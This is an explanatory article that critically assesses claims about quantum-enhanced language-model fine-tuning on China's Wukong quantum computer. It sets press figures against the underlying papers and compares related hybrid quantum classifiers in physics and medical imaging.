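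Someone at a leading Chinese quantum computing company told 刘 that no "killer application" had appeared and that most industrial uses were still at the trial stage. Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, said in Global Times' *Chinese photonic quantum computing firm TuringQ kicks off IPO push* that the commercial test is whether customers will pay for quantum applications at scale. An AI assistant can bring more people to the machine, but they will keep paying only if the quantum chip does something an ordinary computer can't do as cheaply.

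## Fine-tuning a large language model with a quantum circuit

On 7 April 2025 the engineering research centre in Hefei announced that Wukong had fine-tuned an AI model with a billion parameters, which it called a world first. Global Times' *China’s homegrown superconducting quantum computer completes world’s first fine-tuning of billion-parameter AI* (2025) reported that the method used 76% fewer parameters and improved "training effectiveness" by 8.4%. The article also reported that the method lowered the training loss by 15% on counselling dialogues and raised accuracy on maths problems from 68% to 82%.

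The announcement is based on a paper by Kong, Li and colleagues (2025), *Quantum-Enhanced LLM Efficient Fine Tuning*. Guo Guoping is its corresponding author. Dou Menghan and Chen Zhaoyun, who explained the result's importance to the press, are co-authors. The figures reported in the press match those in the paper's first version. A later version renames the method Quantum Tensor Hybrid Adaptation (QTHA) and adds tests.

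The paper uses "billion-parameter" loosely. The two models in the experiments, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, each have about 7 billion parameters. The Star's *First encounter* (2025) reported this as "1 billion parameters". The 76% is easier to misread, because it refers only to the parameters that fine-tuning adds, which are a tiny part of the model.

### Low-rank adaptation

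Fine-tuning every weight of a 7-billion-parameter model takes a lot of memory, so developers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction beside them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, the adapted layer uses

W + BA,

where A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. The number r is the rank. A squeezes the layer's input down to r numbers and B expands them again, so the correction needs only r(d_in + d_out) trainable parameters.

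Kong and colleagues set the rank to 4 and adapted two matrices in each of the model's 28 layers. Both belong to the attention mechanism, which combines information from different tokens. The query projection helps determine which earlier tokens count for the current one, and the value projection determines what information they contribute. In Qwen models of this size the query projection has 3,584 inputs and 3,584 outputs, and the value projection has 3,584 inputs and 512 outputs. The number of trainable parameters is therefore:

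- query projection: 4 × (3,584 + 3,584) = 28,672
- value projection: 4 × (3,584 + 512) = 16,384
- all 28 layers: 28 × (28,672 + 16,384) = 1,261,568

Kong and colleagues report that LoRA trains 1.26 million parameters and their own method trains 0.30 million, or 76% fewer. On one dataset, their method needed 0.57 million, only 55% fewer than LoRA.

The saving of 0.96 million parameters is about 0.01% of the model. At two bytes per parameter, this frees about 2 megabytes, while the model takes up about 15 gigabytes. LoRA had already removed nearly all the trainable parameters before the quantum circuit reduced them further.

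### How the hybrid method works

The hybrid method replaces LoRA's two matrices with a longer chain of steps, one of which is a quantum circuit.

The first change is to store the matrices as matrix product operators (MPOs), a compression technique from physics that runs on ordinary computers. Take a matrix with 64 rows and 64 columns, which has 4,096 entries. Each row number from 0 to 63 can be written as three digits in base 4, and so can each column number. The MPO has one small tensor, or table of numbers, for each digit position. To find an entry of the big matrix, a program uses the first digits of the row and column to pick a small matrix from the first tensor, does the same for the second and third digits, and multiplies the three together:

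W = Tr[w⁽¹⁾ w⁽²⁾ w⁽³⁾].

The size of these small matrices is the bond dimension, D. If position k has Iₖ possible input digits and Jₖ possible output digits, an MPO with n positions contains

D(I₁J₁ + IₙJₙ) + D²(I₂J₂ + … + Iₙ₋₁Jₙ₋₁)

numbers. In the example, with D = 2, this comes to 2 × (16 + 16) + 4 × 16 = 128 instead of 4,096. The price is flexibility, because an MPO with a small bond dimension can represent only matrices whose digit positions depend weakly on one another.

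In the later version of the paper, an input passes through the adapter as follows:

1. A first MPO compresses the input, and a small classical layer reduces it further, to one number per qubit.
2. Each number becomes a rotation angle. Starting from all zeros, the circuit prepares |ψ(x)⟩ = R_Y(x₁) ⊗ … ⊗ R_Y(x_q)|0…0⟩, where R_Y is a rotation gate and q is the number of qubits.
3. The trained part of the circuit acts. Each of its layers has one adjustable rotation per qubit and adjustable two-qubit gates, called controlled-RZ gates, which entangle the qubits. The result is a state |φ(x)⟩.
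4. Measuring each qubit over many shots gives its average value of Z, yᵢ = ⟨φ(x)|Zᵢ|φ(x)⟩, which lies between −1 and 1.
5. The program mixes these averages, O_q, with the output of the classical layer, O_c, using trained weights: Õ = W_q O_q + W_c O_c.
6. A second classical layer and a second MPO expand the mixture to the size of the layer's output.

The first version multiplied the quantum and classical outputs together instead of adding them.

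In a one-qubit circuit, the rotations by the input angle x and the trained angle θ add up, so the average of Z is cos(x + θ). With several entangled qubits, the outputs are longer combinations of sines and cosines. Kong and colleagues argue that circuits are therefore good at learning periodic patterns, while MPOs are better at abrupt ones, so the combination should be more expressive than either alone. This is a reasonable motivation, but an ordinary program can also calculate sines and cosines.

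The circuit also removes one of LoRA's practical advantages. After LoRA training, a developer can add BA to W once, and the adapted model then runs as fast as the original. The hybrid adapter can't be added to W because its cosines make it nonlinear, so a computer or a quantum chip has to run it for every token.

### What ran on the chip

Global Times reported that the fine-tuning ran on Wukong, and CGTN (2025) reported that Chen called it the first real-world application of quantum computing to large-model tasks. The paper's claim is narrower. Kong and colleagues write that they compared training methods using "quantum circuit simulations" in the software packages PyTorch and PyVQNet. They describe their hardware result as the first quantum computing *inference* (running an already trained model) for a large language model.

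The software did connect the model to the real chip. It translated each circuit into OriginIR, sent groups of circuits to Origin's cloud, waited for the results and passed them to the next layer of the network. The number of circuits per batch was

T = B × Q,

where B is the number of inputs in the batch and Q the number of qubits. With 64 inputs and four qubits, for example, T would be 256, which fits the "hundreds of quantum tasks" per batch in the press report. Most of these circuits look unnecessary. The software made a separate circuit for each measured quantity, but every shot returns a 0 or 1 for all the qubits, so one circuit per input would have given all the averages.

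A rough estimate suggests that training on the chip would have been impractical. The smallest experiments used 300 examples, 270 for training. If each example had 500 tokens, each of the 56 adapted matrices had its own four-qubit circuit, and the software needed four circuits per input, one pass through the training data would take about 30 million circuits. That is about 150,000 tasks at the maximum of 200 circuits per task. Wukong had completed only about 350,000 tasks for all its users by April 2025. Training also requires calculating how the loss would change with each angle, which normally takes at least two more runs per angle on a real chip.

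The published evidence suggests that ordinary computers did the training and Wukong then ran a trained model's circuits. Chen told Global Times that the work proved existing hardware "capable of supporting" fine-tuning, which is vague enough to cover this. The team could have trained a few steps on Wukong, or trained with the circuit in only one layer, and left this out of the paper, but that is a more complicated explanation.

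### The training results

The experiments used samples from three public datasets. CPsyCounD contains Chinese counselling dialogues, R1-Distill-SFT contains school maths problems with worked solutions, and the third is a Chinese collection of questions and answers generated by the DeepSeek-R1 model. The samples had 300, 600, 1,000 or 3,000 examples, with a tenth held back for validation. Besides LoRA, Kong and colleagues tested QuanTA, a fine-tuning method that borrows ideas from quantum circuits but runs entirely on ordinary computers. It had 1.37 million trainable parameters.

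The training loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in the examples it is learning from. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The validation loss is the same average for examples held back from training, so it better indicates how the model will do on new text. The table gives the results from the paper's first version.

| Dataset | Examples | Training: LoRA | Training: hybrid | Validation: LoRA | Validation: QuanTA | Validation: hybrid |
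|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 300 | 1.805 | 1.529 | 1.606 | 1.512 | 1.475 |
| Counselling | 600 | 1.657 | 1.512 | 1.514 | 1.478 | 1.464 |
| Counselling | 1,000 | 1.577 | 1.497 | 1.447 | 1.437 | 1.464 |
| School maths | 300 | 0.179 | 0.155 | 0.182 | 0.173 | 0.174 |
| School maths | 600 | 0.172 | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.159 | 0.166 |
| School maths | 1,000 | 0.169 | 0.162 | 0.160 | 0.159 | 0.164 |

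The 15% reduction reported in the press comes from the first row, where the training loss fell from 1.805 to 1.529. This is the most favourable of the six comparisons. The reduction was 5% with 1,000 counselling examples and 4% with 1,000 maths examples.

The validation losses are less favorable to the hybrid method. Its loss was lower than LoRA's on both datasets with 300 examples, but higher on both with 1,000. QuanTA had a lower validation loss than the hybrid in four of the six rows. The validation sets had only 30 to 100 examples, so some of these differences may be due to chance, but on both datasets the hybrid method helped less as the amount of data increased.

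One likely reason is that the hybrid learns faster at the start. For counselling, LoRA's training loss is higher than its validation loss, although models usually do better on text they have trained on. This makes sense if the training loss is an average over the whole run, including the early steps when the model had learned little. A low training loss would then mainly reflect a quick start, which matters less in a longer run. A higher learning rate, which makes each adjustment larger, might give LoRA a quicker start too. The later version of the paper reports training losses up to 17% below LoRA's and, in some cases, 20% faster convergence, which could have the same explanation.

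Kong and colleagues also compared the models' answers with reference answers. BLEU-4, a score based on shared four-word sequences, rose from 13.459 with LoRA to 14.593 with the hybrid on counselling, and from 59.635 to 61.615 on school maths. The ROUGE scores, which measure how much of the reference text an answer covers, were also higher for the hybrid. These scores are a weak test of counselling because a good reply can share few words with the reference. They also don't consistently improve as validation loss falls. On counselling, QuanTA had a lower loss than LoRA at every sample size but scored only 8.650 on BLEU-4.

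The press figure of 8.4% for "training effectiveness" may come from either of two results. BLEU-4 on counselling rose by 8.4%, and training loss with 600 examples fell by an average of 8.4% across the two datasets in the table. The Star described the figure as an improvement in "training performance", which is equally unclear.

### The maths test

The jump from 68% to 82% is a real result from the first version, but "accuracy" is not quite the right name for it. Kong and colleagues graded the answers in four ways:

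| Measure | LoRA | QuanTA | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reasoning is complete | 78% | 84% | 96% |
| The answer is complete | 68% | 74% | 94% |
| The correct result appears anywhere in the reasoning | 82% | 82% | 86% |
| The correct result appears in the answer itself | 68% | 68% | 82% |

The press reported the last row, which the paper calls "strict accuracy". The measure labelled just "accuracy" rose much less, from 82% to 86%.

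The gap between these rows suggests that the hybrid model was better at finishing its answers than at maths. Kong and colleagues limited the models to 1,024 tokens. The LoRA model reached the correct result somewhere in its text 82% of the time but gave a complete answer only 68% of the time, so it seems to have often run out of tokens. If an answer must be complete to count as strictly correct, every answer the LoRA model completed was correct. The hybrid model completed 94% of its answers and got 82% right, so about one in eight of its complete answers was wrong. Conciseness is useful, but a higher token limit might have helped the LoRA model just as much.

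The test was also small. All the percentages in the table are even numbers, as they would be with 50 questions. If so, the number of correct answers rose from 34 to 41 on strict accuracy and from 41 to 43 on ordinary accuracy.

The percentages in the later version are consistent with a test of 30 questions, in which case the largest gain, from 83% to 100%, would be five questions. A standard way to judge such a gap is to look only at the questions on which the two methods differed. Since one method got everything right, it must have won all five of these. If the methods were equally good, each of the five would be like a coin toss, and the chance of all five going the same way, in either direction, would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. The result therefore narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, although Kong and colleagues call their gains on these measures statistically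 significant. They also used several measures, which makes it more likely that at least one would show a large gap by luck.

### Whether noise could help

The later version reports that the model scored higher when its circuits ran on Wukong than when they ran on a noiseless simulator. This is surprising because training had adjusted the rest of the adapter to the simulator's exact outputs, and Wukong's gates and readout make frequent errors.

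Kong and colleagues suggest that noise may help a language model reason. They argue that the model outputs a list of probabilities and a token affects the result only if its probability is high enough, so small disturbances get filtered out. They also argue that because quantum measurement and language models are both probabilistic, noise might "implicitly calibrate" the probabilities and make the reasoning more consistent.

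The first part explains why noise might do no harm. If the best token has a probability of 90%, a small disturbance won't change the choice. But a disturbance that doesn't change the choice can't raise the score either. When two tokens are nearly tied, noise can change the choice, and in a long chain of reasoning one different token can lead to a different answer. That change could turn a right answer into a wrong one just as easily as the reverse.

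The second part rests on an analogy between two processes that both involve probabilities, but this similarity doesn't mean that errors in one will correct errors in the other. Noise can sometimes help, for example when a model is stuck repeating the same phrase. Ordinary software can easily add that kind of randomness, and most chat assistants already do so when they choose among likely tokens.

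With about 30 questions, chance is a better explanation, since each question is worth more than three percentage points. Running the same questions on Wukong many times could show whether the advantage persists. Another experiment could add artificial noise as large as Wukong's to the simulator's outputs. If the scores rose by the same amount, the benefit would come from randomness in general and wouldn't require a quantum chip.

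### What produced the saving

Kong and colleagues replaced LoRA's matrices with MPOs and added a quantum circuit at the same time. They attribute the reduction in parameters to the MPOs, which are classical. The circuit probably contains very few of the 0.30 million parameters. A four-qubit circuit with one layer, for example, would have about eight trained angles, or fewer than 500 across all 56 adapted matrices.

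The circuit could still be responsible for the lower training loss. Testing this would require replacing it with a small classical layer of the same size and training again with everything else unchanged. The paper doesn't include this comparison, so its results can't show that the circuit does anything the classical layer couldn't.

An even simpler comparison would use plain LoRA at rank 1. Lowering the rank from 4 to 1 cuts the trainable parameters from 1.26 million to 0.315 million, close to the hybrid's 0.30 million. If rank-1 LoRA did about as well as rank 4 on these small datasets, the 76% reduction would not require tensor networks or qubits.

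No independent team appears to have published a replication of the Wukong experiment. But other companies have since put quantum circuits into language models, and some of them ran the kind of comparison that the Wukong experiment lacked.

### IonQ's review classifier

In *Quantum Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Kim, Mei and colleagues (2025) at IonQ, a US company that builds quantum computers from trapped ions, used a much smaller model, which has about 110 million parameters and turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They left the model unchanged and trained a new final stage, or "head", to decide whether a film review was positive or negative. In the head, an encoder shrinks the 768 numbers and a parameterised circuit makes the decision. The encoder imitates a quantum circuit but is meant to run on an ordinary computer. In this study, the decision circuit was simulated too.

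The best hybrid head classified 92.70% of the reviews correctly with 886 parameters. The best ordinary neural network in the same position reached 91.44% with 148,034 parameters. When Kim and colleagues kept the decision circuit but replaced the encoder with a neural network, the best result was 92.13%. Retraining the whole language model with a classical head gave 93.62% accuracy.

This is better evidence than the Wukong paper offers, because it compares the quantum part with classical replacements on thousands of reviews. But each figure is the best from a range of settings, which favours whichever method had more tries or more variable results. With only one encoder, the best hybrid reached 91.75%, barely ahead of the neural network, so most of the lead came from adding the second encoder, which would stay on an ordinary computer.

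A year later, Knitter, Kim and colleagues ran a modified version of the head, with a simple classical encoder, on a real trapped-ion machine (*Measuring Accuracy and Energy-to-Solution of Quantum Fine-Tuning of Foundational AI Models*, 2026). They trained it on a simulator that imitated the machine's noise and then used the machine to classify 250 reviews. The largest circuit had 18 qubits and 63 two-qubit gates, and each review took 20,000 shots.

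The machine got 90.8% of the 250 reviews right. The same circuit scored 92.06% on a noiseless simulator and 91.40% on a noisy one. Noise therefore lowered the accuracy, the opposite of what happened with Wukong. The circuits with 10, 12, 14 and 16 qubits also did worse on the machine than on the noiseless simulator. Filtering the results further raised the 18-qubit score to 91.2%, but Knitter and colleagues chose the filter's settings using the same reviews and call the filtered score an upper bound.

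The two simple classical methods used for comparison scored 89.56% and 89.06%. The quantum machine beat the better one by about three reviews out of 250, well within the margin of error. The neural network heads in the 2025 study outscored both classical methods, and the best of them, at 91.44%, also beat the quantum machine.

Knitter and colleagues also measured electricity use. The quantum machine's consumption rose roughly in proportion to the number of qubits, while that of a graphics chip simulating the circuit roughly doubled with each extra qubit once the circuits were large enough. They estimate from measurements on up to 28 qubits that the two would use the same amount of electricity at about 34 qubits. This compares only two ways of running the same circuit, so it doesn't show that a quantum computer could classify reviews with less energy than the simple classical methods, which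 don't need the circuit.

### Multiverse Computing's language models

The Spanish company Multiverse Computing has put quantum circuits inside text-generating models, which is closer to what Kong and colleagues did. Its researchers judge their models mainly by perplexity, a measure derived from the loss. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions of the next token are on average as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

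In *Quantum Large Language Models via Tensor Network Disentanglers*, Aizpurua, Lorén and colleagues (2024) rewrote one weight matrix from a small model as two quantum circuits with a matrix product operator between them. In the paper's 2026 revision, the classical part of the matrix shrinks from 110,592 parameters to 36, while perplexity rises by only 0.26%. The missing parameters have mostly moved into the two circuits, which contain at least as many as the original matrix. A version with two-qubit gates ran partly on an IBM quantum chip and correctly answered the question "What is 9 times 6?" The paper does not aim to show a quantum advantage in cost or speed.

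The company's next experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, a popular model about the size of those in the Wukong paper. *Quantum-enhanced Large Language Models on Quantum Hardware via Cayley Unitary Adapters* (Aizpurua, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes an adapter that splits 4,096 numbers inside the model into 1,024 groups of four and transforms each group with a two-qubit circuit. The adapter has 6,144 trainable parameters and lowered perplexity by 1.4%, from 8.877 to 8.752. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose only from 69.3% to 69.5%.

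Ordinary computers did the training and calculated the perplexity. The IBM chip confirmed two MMLU answers that the adapted model got right and the original got wrong. Running one full sequence took about 4 hours and 24 minutes. Each circuit multiplies four numbers by a four-by-four matrix and adjusts the signs, which an ordinary processor does almost instantly. Aizpurua and colleagues say that the circuits are easy to simulate and that the hardware run shows feasibility, not an advantage.

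Simulated hardware noise slightly raised the perplexity of Llama with the two-qubit adapter, from 8.752 to 8.759. In a smaller model with three-qubit circuits, which need far more gates, noise raised perplexity 35-fold and made the text incoherent. Neither result supports the idea that noise improves reasoning.

Aizpurua and colleagues claim the first quantum enhancement of a full-size language model that generates text on real quantum hardware. They cite the Wukong paper among earlier proposals, which they describe as limited to simulators, to classification or to a small scale. If Wukong did run circuits for a 7-billion-parameter model, as Kong and colleagues report, that description is unfair to their work. The two papers' claims to be first are hard to reconcile, and neither claim requires the quantum chip to have been useful.

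#### The missing comparison, in another model

In November 2026 Multiverse and the University of Toronto published the kind of test that the Wukong paper lacks. In *Multi-head Quantum Neural Networks*, Amoussou, Aizpurua and colleagues (2026) removed whole blocks from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained a small hybrid module to replace them. The module splits the model's 2,048 internal numbers among 32 circuits of eight qubits each. Of its 145,281 trainable parameters, about 90% are in a classical layer that combines the measured averages, and only 1,920 are gate angles.

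One such module replaced eight consecutive blocks, or 16% of the model's parameters, and perplexity on a standard test rose by only 0.9%. Those blocks were among the least important in the model, so Amoussou and colleagues also replaced a single block that matters much more, and compared several substitutes. The table gives the perplexities, with the spread over three training runs.

| What takes the block's place | Perplexity |
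|---|---|
| The original block | 8.67 |
| Nothing | 11.94 |
| The module without its circuits and the layer that reads them | 12.79 ± 0.84 |
| The full hybrid module | 9.31 ± 0.08 |
| A classical neural network of about the same size | 9.01 ± 0.03 |

The module does much worse without the circuits and the layer that reads their output, so they contribute something. But a classical network with about as many parameters does better than the full module.

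Further tests showed that the circuits' quantum features were not the reason for the module's success. Perplexity improved when Amoussou and colleagues switched off the gates that entangle the qubits. It also improved when they left the gate angles at their starting values or set them at random, and trained only the rest. A plausible explanation is that the circuits supply varied curves, which the classical layer learns to combine, and random curves can work well for this. Each test used only one or two training runs, so the improvements may not be reliable, but the results give no sign that entanglement or trained gates help.

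The team also ran the trained circuits on a 156-qubit IBM chip, including for two 15-token texts. Like Aizpurua and colleagues, they claim no quantum advantage.

The Wukong adapter has a different design, so these results don't prove that its circuit was useless. But they show why a hybrid model's lower loss is only weak evidence that the quantum part helped until someone has tried a classical substitute.

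Two other studies from autumn 2026 give similar reasons for caution. *Can Quantum Layers offer Performance and Security Advantages in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) tested quantum circuits in a model that handles both images and text. LoRA alone reached 79.0% accuracy. Training only the quantum module gave 56% to 64%, and training it together with LoRA or the whole model gave about 78% to 81%, so the classical training accounted for most of the performance. *SQUARE* (2026) uses a quantum circuit only as a design for a compact adapter, which runs on ordinary computers once trained.

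## Classifiers and predictions run on Origin's machines

A classifier sorts data into categories, such as malignant and benign tumours. Classification suits a slow quantum chip better than text generation does, because it needs only one result per image or patient, whereas a language model has to generate every token. Researchers were testing classifiers on Origin's hardware by 2022. Most of these classifiers use either a trained circuit or a quantum kernel.

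### Trained circuits and quantum kernels

A trained classifier is a parameterised circuit whose measured averages give a score for each category. In hybrid versions, an ordinary neural network first reduces an image to a few numbers, usually one per qubit.

A quantum kernel needs no trained angles. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two data points are. Here a circuit turns each data point x into a quantum state |Φ(x)⟩, and the kernel is the squared overlap of two such states:

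k(x, x′) = |⟨Φ(x)|Φ(x′)⟩|².

The kernel is 1 if the two states are identical and 0 if a measurement could always tell them apart. To estimate it, the machine runs the circuit for x′ and then the circuit for x in reverse. If x and x′ are the same, the second circuit undoes the first and every qubit returns to 0. The share of shots in which all the qubits give 0 estimates the kernel.

Suppose two patients each have two measurements, scaled to angles, and each angle rotates one qubit. Patient A has 20° and 50°, and patient B has 80° and 140°. A rotation by x puts a qubit in the state cos(x/2)|0⟩ + sin(x/2)|1⟩, so the overlap of two such qubits is the cosine of half the difference between their angles. The differences here are 60° and 90°, which gives

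k(A, B) = cos²(30°) × cos²(45°) = 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375.

In 1,000 shots, about 375 would come out as 00, with a typical scatter of 15.

An ordinary program called a support vector machine (SVM) then does the classifying. Each training point xᵢ has a label yᵢ, which is +1 or −1, and the program finds a weight αᵢ for each point and an offset b. The category of a new point x is the sign of

Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b.

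Training points that resemble the new one therefore count most. The quantum chip only supplies the similarities.

SVMs can also use classical kernels. The most common is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−γd²), where d is the distance between the points and γ is adjustable. With γ = 1/4 and the angles in radians, it gives 0.41 for patients A and B, close to the quantum value of 0.375. The values are close because cos²(δ/2) nearly equals exp(−δ²/4) when the angle difference δ is small. Without entangling gates, a quantum kernel is a product of one-qubit terms like cos²(δ/2), so a pocket calculator can compute it.

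### A Higgs boson study on six qubits

Fadol, Sha and colleagues (2022), in *Application of Quantum Machine Learning in a Higgs Physics Study*, ran a quantum kernel on Wuyuan, an earlier Origin machine with six qubits. Chinese physicists have proposed a collider about 100 kilometres around that would produce over a million Higgs bosons. The researchers used the kernel to try to distinguish simulated collisions in which a Higgs boson decays into two photons from similar background collisions. They described each collision with six numbers, including the energy of the photon pair, and assigned each number to one qubit.

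The usual score for such a task is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen Higgs collision above a randomly chosen background one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. With 100 collisions for training and 100 for testing, the AUC was 0.894 on Wuyuan, 0.880 on IBM's Nairobi machine and 0.925 on a noiseless simulator.

Fadol and colleagues give no margin of error for these three figures. If half of the test collisions contained a Higgs boson, each figure has a standard error of about 0.03, so the test can't show which machine was better. Hardware noise may well explain the gap to the simulator, but some of it could be due to chance.

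The team also compared the quantum kernel with a classical one, using 12,500 collisions and simulators only. Both methods used the same data and tuning procedure. The quantum kernel scored 0.940 ± 0.001, slightly below the 0.947 ± 0.002 of an SVM with an RBF kernel. Fadol and colleagues reasonably describe the two as similar.

The chip handled only 200 collisions because each pair compared needs its own circuit. Comparing 100 training points with one another takes 4,950 circuits, and comparing each of 100 test points with each training point takes another 10,000. The team used 10,000 shots per circuit, so at a fifth of a millisecond per shot, all the circuits together take about eight hours. The full set of 12,500 collisions would need about 69 million circuits and more than four years. A simulator can calculate the 64 amplitudes for each collision once and then compare the stored lists.

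Calculating the kernel may not even have required the 64 amplitudes. In the circuit as the paper describes it, the rotations on each qubit come before the controlled-NOT gates. If this sequence isn't repeated, the controlled-NOTs cancel when the second circuit runs in reverse, because they don't depend on the data. The kernel would then be a product of six one-qubit terms, and the controlled-NOTs would have added only noise on real hardware.

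Wukong-180 has 30 times as many qubits as the machine in this study. The classifiers have grown much less.

### Breast images on Wukong

The most detailed study on the 72-qubit Wukong appeared in August 2025. In *Quantum integration in swin transformer mitigates overfitting in breast cancer screening*, Xie, Yang and colleagues classified abnormal areas in mammograms as malignant or benign. Several of the team work for Origin Quantum, including Dou Menghan, who also co-wrote the fine-tuning paper. The task was narrower than screening, because the images were already cropped to areas that someone had marked and the model didn't have to find a tumour.

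The team used a Chinese collection of 2,601 cases from 1,525 patients, training on the earliest 70%, adjusting settings on the next 10% and testing on the latest 20%. A second test used 107 cases from a hospital in Porto.

Xie and colleagues started with Swin Transformer, a neural network for images already trained on a large general collection of photographs. Near its end, the network reduces each mammogram to 8 or 16 numbers. They replaced one classical layer at that point with a circuit of 8 or 16 qubits and trained the whole network on a simulator. The table shows the results with 16 qubits. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of malignant cases classified correctly and the share of benign cases classified correctly.

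| Test | Model | Balanced accuracy (95% interval) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, about 520 cases | Classical | 0.898 (0.871–0.924) | 0.955 |
| China, about 520 cases | Hybrid, simulated | 0.904 (0.877–0.928) | 0.960 |
| Porto, 107 cases | Classical | 0.774 (0.686–0.857) | 0.876 |
| Porto, 107 cases | Hybrid, simulated | 0.802 (0.716–0.881) | 0.860 |
| China, 96 of the cases | Hybrid, simulated | 0.849 | 0.948 |
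| China, 96 of the cases | Hybrid, on Wukong | 0.850 | 0.958 |

The paper's summary highlights a 3.62% improvement in balanced accuracy. This is a relative increase; in the Porto test, balanced accuracy rose 2.8 percentage points, from 0.774 to 0.802. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 72 malignant and 35 benign cases, in which the classical model caught 58 cancers and the hybrid caught 62, with the same number of false alarms. If the models disagreed on only those four cases and were equally accurate, one of them would get all four right by chance about one time in eight. The hybrid had a lower AUC in the same test, and the paper's significance test found no statistically significant difference in AUC between the two.

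The summary also reports 62.5% fewer parameters. The classical layer connects 16 numbers to 16 numbers, which takes 256 weights, not counting offsets. The circuit has two layers of 16 qubits with three angles per qubit, or 96 angles in total. This saves 160 parameters in a network of about 88 million.

#### What Wukong contributed

Only the last row of the table required the quantum computer. Xie and colleagues chose 96 test images at random and ran the trained circuits on the chip. They picked the physical qubits by hand, avoided weak connections and matched the circuit to the chip's layout so that it needed no extra gates. They also corrected for readout errors. These precautions made sense because the chip's T2, according to the paper, is only 1.84 microseconds, about a quarter of that of the 102-qubit version.

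Wukong and the simulator were practically tied in the 16-qubit case, although the paper describes Wukong's results as better. The reported percentages are consistent with 57 malignant and 39 benign images. On those counts, Wukong caught three more cancers than the simulator but raised two more false alarms, so it classified one more image correctly overall.

Still, matching a noiseless simulator is a respectable result for a noisy machine. It may have done so partly because noise tends to shrink all the measured averages towards zero by a similar factor. This keeps the scores in roughly the same order, and the AUC depends only on that order, so classification on a quantum chip tolerates noise fairly well.

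The South China Morning Post, citing the state-run China News Service, reported that the quantum computer could process medical images "exponentially faster". The paper compares accuracy, and its results don't support any claim about speed.

### Esophagitis and AI-generated images

Radiotherapy for cancer of the oesophagus often inflames the healthy lining, a condition called radiation esophagitis. Predicting it before treatment could help doctors adjust the dose. Quantum Computing Report writes that researchers used quantum machine learning in early 2026 to predict the condition and found metabolic biomarkers that are hard to isolate with classical models. The article says the work ran on Wukong-180, but that machine opened in May, so the researchers probably used its predecessor.

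The article doesn't give the number of patients or qubits, a classical baseline or a score. It may refer to the same project as Congying Xie's conference talk, *Pretreatment Radiation Esophagitis Prediction Using Quantum Machine Learning in Esophageal Cancer Patients*. Xie works at a hospital in Wenzhou and isn't one of the breast-imaging researchers.

*Combined deep learning and radiomics in pretreatment radiation esophagitis prediction* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier classical study from Wenzhou, had 273 patients, with 152 for training, 66 for an internal test and 55 for an external one. With 55 patients, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. If the quantum study was of similar size, only a very large lead over a classical model would be convincing. To support the claim about biomarkers, the same ones would also have to turn up in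 a new group of patients.

The evidence on detecting AI-generated images is more informative, although it doesn't show a benefit from the quantum chip. Quantum Computing Report mentions hybrid networks on Origin's platform that detect such images, but again gives no results. Xing, Fang and colleagues (2026), including Guo Guoping and Chen Zhaoyun, studied the problem in *Quantum-Inspired Fine-Tuning for Few-Shot AIGC Detection via Phase-Structured Reparameterization*. "AIGC" stands for AI-generated content, and a "few-shot" detector learns from only a few examples.

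Researchers put a simulated quantum circuit inside a LoRA adapter, the small trainable correction used in fine-tuning. It beat ordinary LoRA by more than 5% in accuracy. They attributed the gain to the way the circuit handles phase and to the fact that its operations preserve a vector's length. They then built a fully classical adapter with a similar structure, using the Hilbert transform, a standard tool in signal processing. It was about as accurate as the quantum version and needed much less computation.

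Some of the people who worked on the Wukong fine-tuning paper carried out this comparison, which that paper lacks. The quantum circuit supplied useful ideas, but the detector didn't need a quantum computer. Xing and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Xu and colleagues in which a quantum circuit made the final decision about each image and outperformed classical algorithms. Quantum Computing Report may have had that research in mind.

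One common test set for this kind of detector is also called Wukong. It contains pictures from an image generator of that name, so a "Wukong" score in a benchmark listing is unrelated to the quantum computer.

### Power, finance and drug discovery

Origin Quantum advertises tools for forecasting electricity demand, diagnosing faults in power grids, pricing options, detecting financial anomalies and screening drug candidates. Its product page lists no study or score for any of them. The page describes the financial tools as "quantum and quantum-inspired", so some of them may run entirely on ordinary computers. The South China Morning Post also mentions work with Fudan University on small-molecule drugs and crystal structures.

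Medicine remains the best-documented field. The hospital behind the breast study still works with the company. *A Flexible Hybrid Quantum-classical Training Framework* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deals with outlining tumours and nearby organs on CT scans for radiotherapy.

### Why researchers expect gains on small datasets

Hospital datasets often cover a few hundred patients, with thousands of measurements for each. A large neural network can overfit such a dataset, memorising it and then doing badly on new patients. Xie and colleagues argue that a quantum circuit helps because its number of angles grows in proportion to the number of qubits N, while a classical layer between N inputs and N outputs needs N² weights. They also cite theoretical work suggesting that quantum models can learn from less data.

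Their training curves fit this argument. The hybrid's loss was slightly higher than the classical network's on the training images. On the validation images it was lower, by 0.135 with 8 qubits and 0.015 with 16. But the circuit also differs from the classical layer in that its outputs always lie between −1 and 1. This may stop the network from becoming overconfident, and confident mistakes raise the loss steeply. A classical layer could have the same output limits. It could also have the same number of parameters, since a rank-3 layer built like LoRA has 3 × (16 + 16) = 96 weights. The paper doesn't test a classical layer with either change.

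Another argument for using a quantum computer is that it represents data in a large space, where categories that overlap in the original measurements might separate. Sixteen qubits, for example, have 65,536 amplitudes. Researchers at IBM and the Cleveland Clinic are exploring this idea for blood tests, where the signs of early lung cancer are numerous and related in complicated ways. *Quantum Kernel Estimation for the Discovery of Early Lung Cancer Detection* (Javidi, Zajichek and colleagues, 2026) compared quantum kernels, calculated exactly on a simulator, with a classical SVM.

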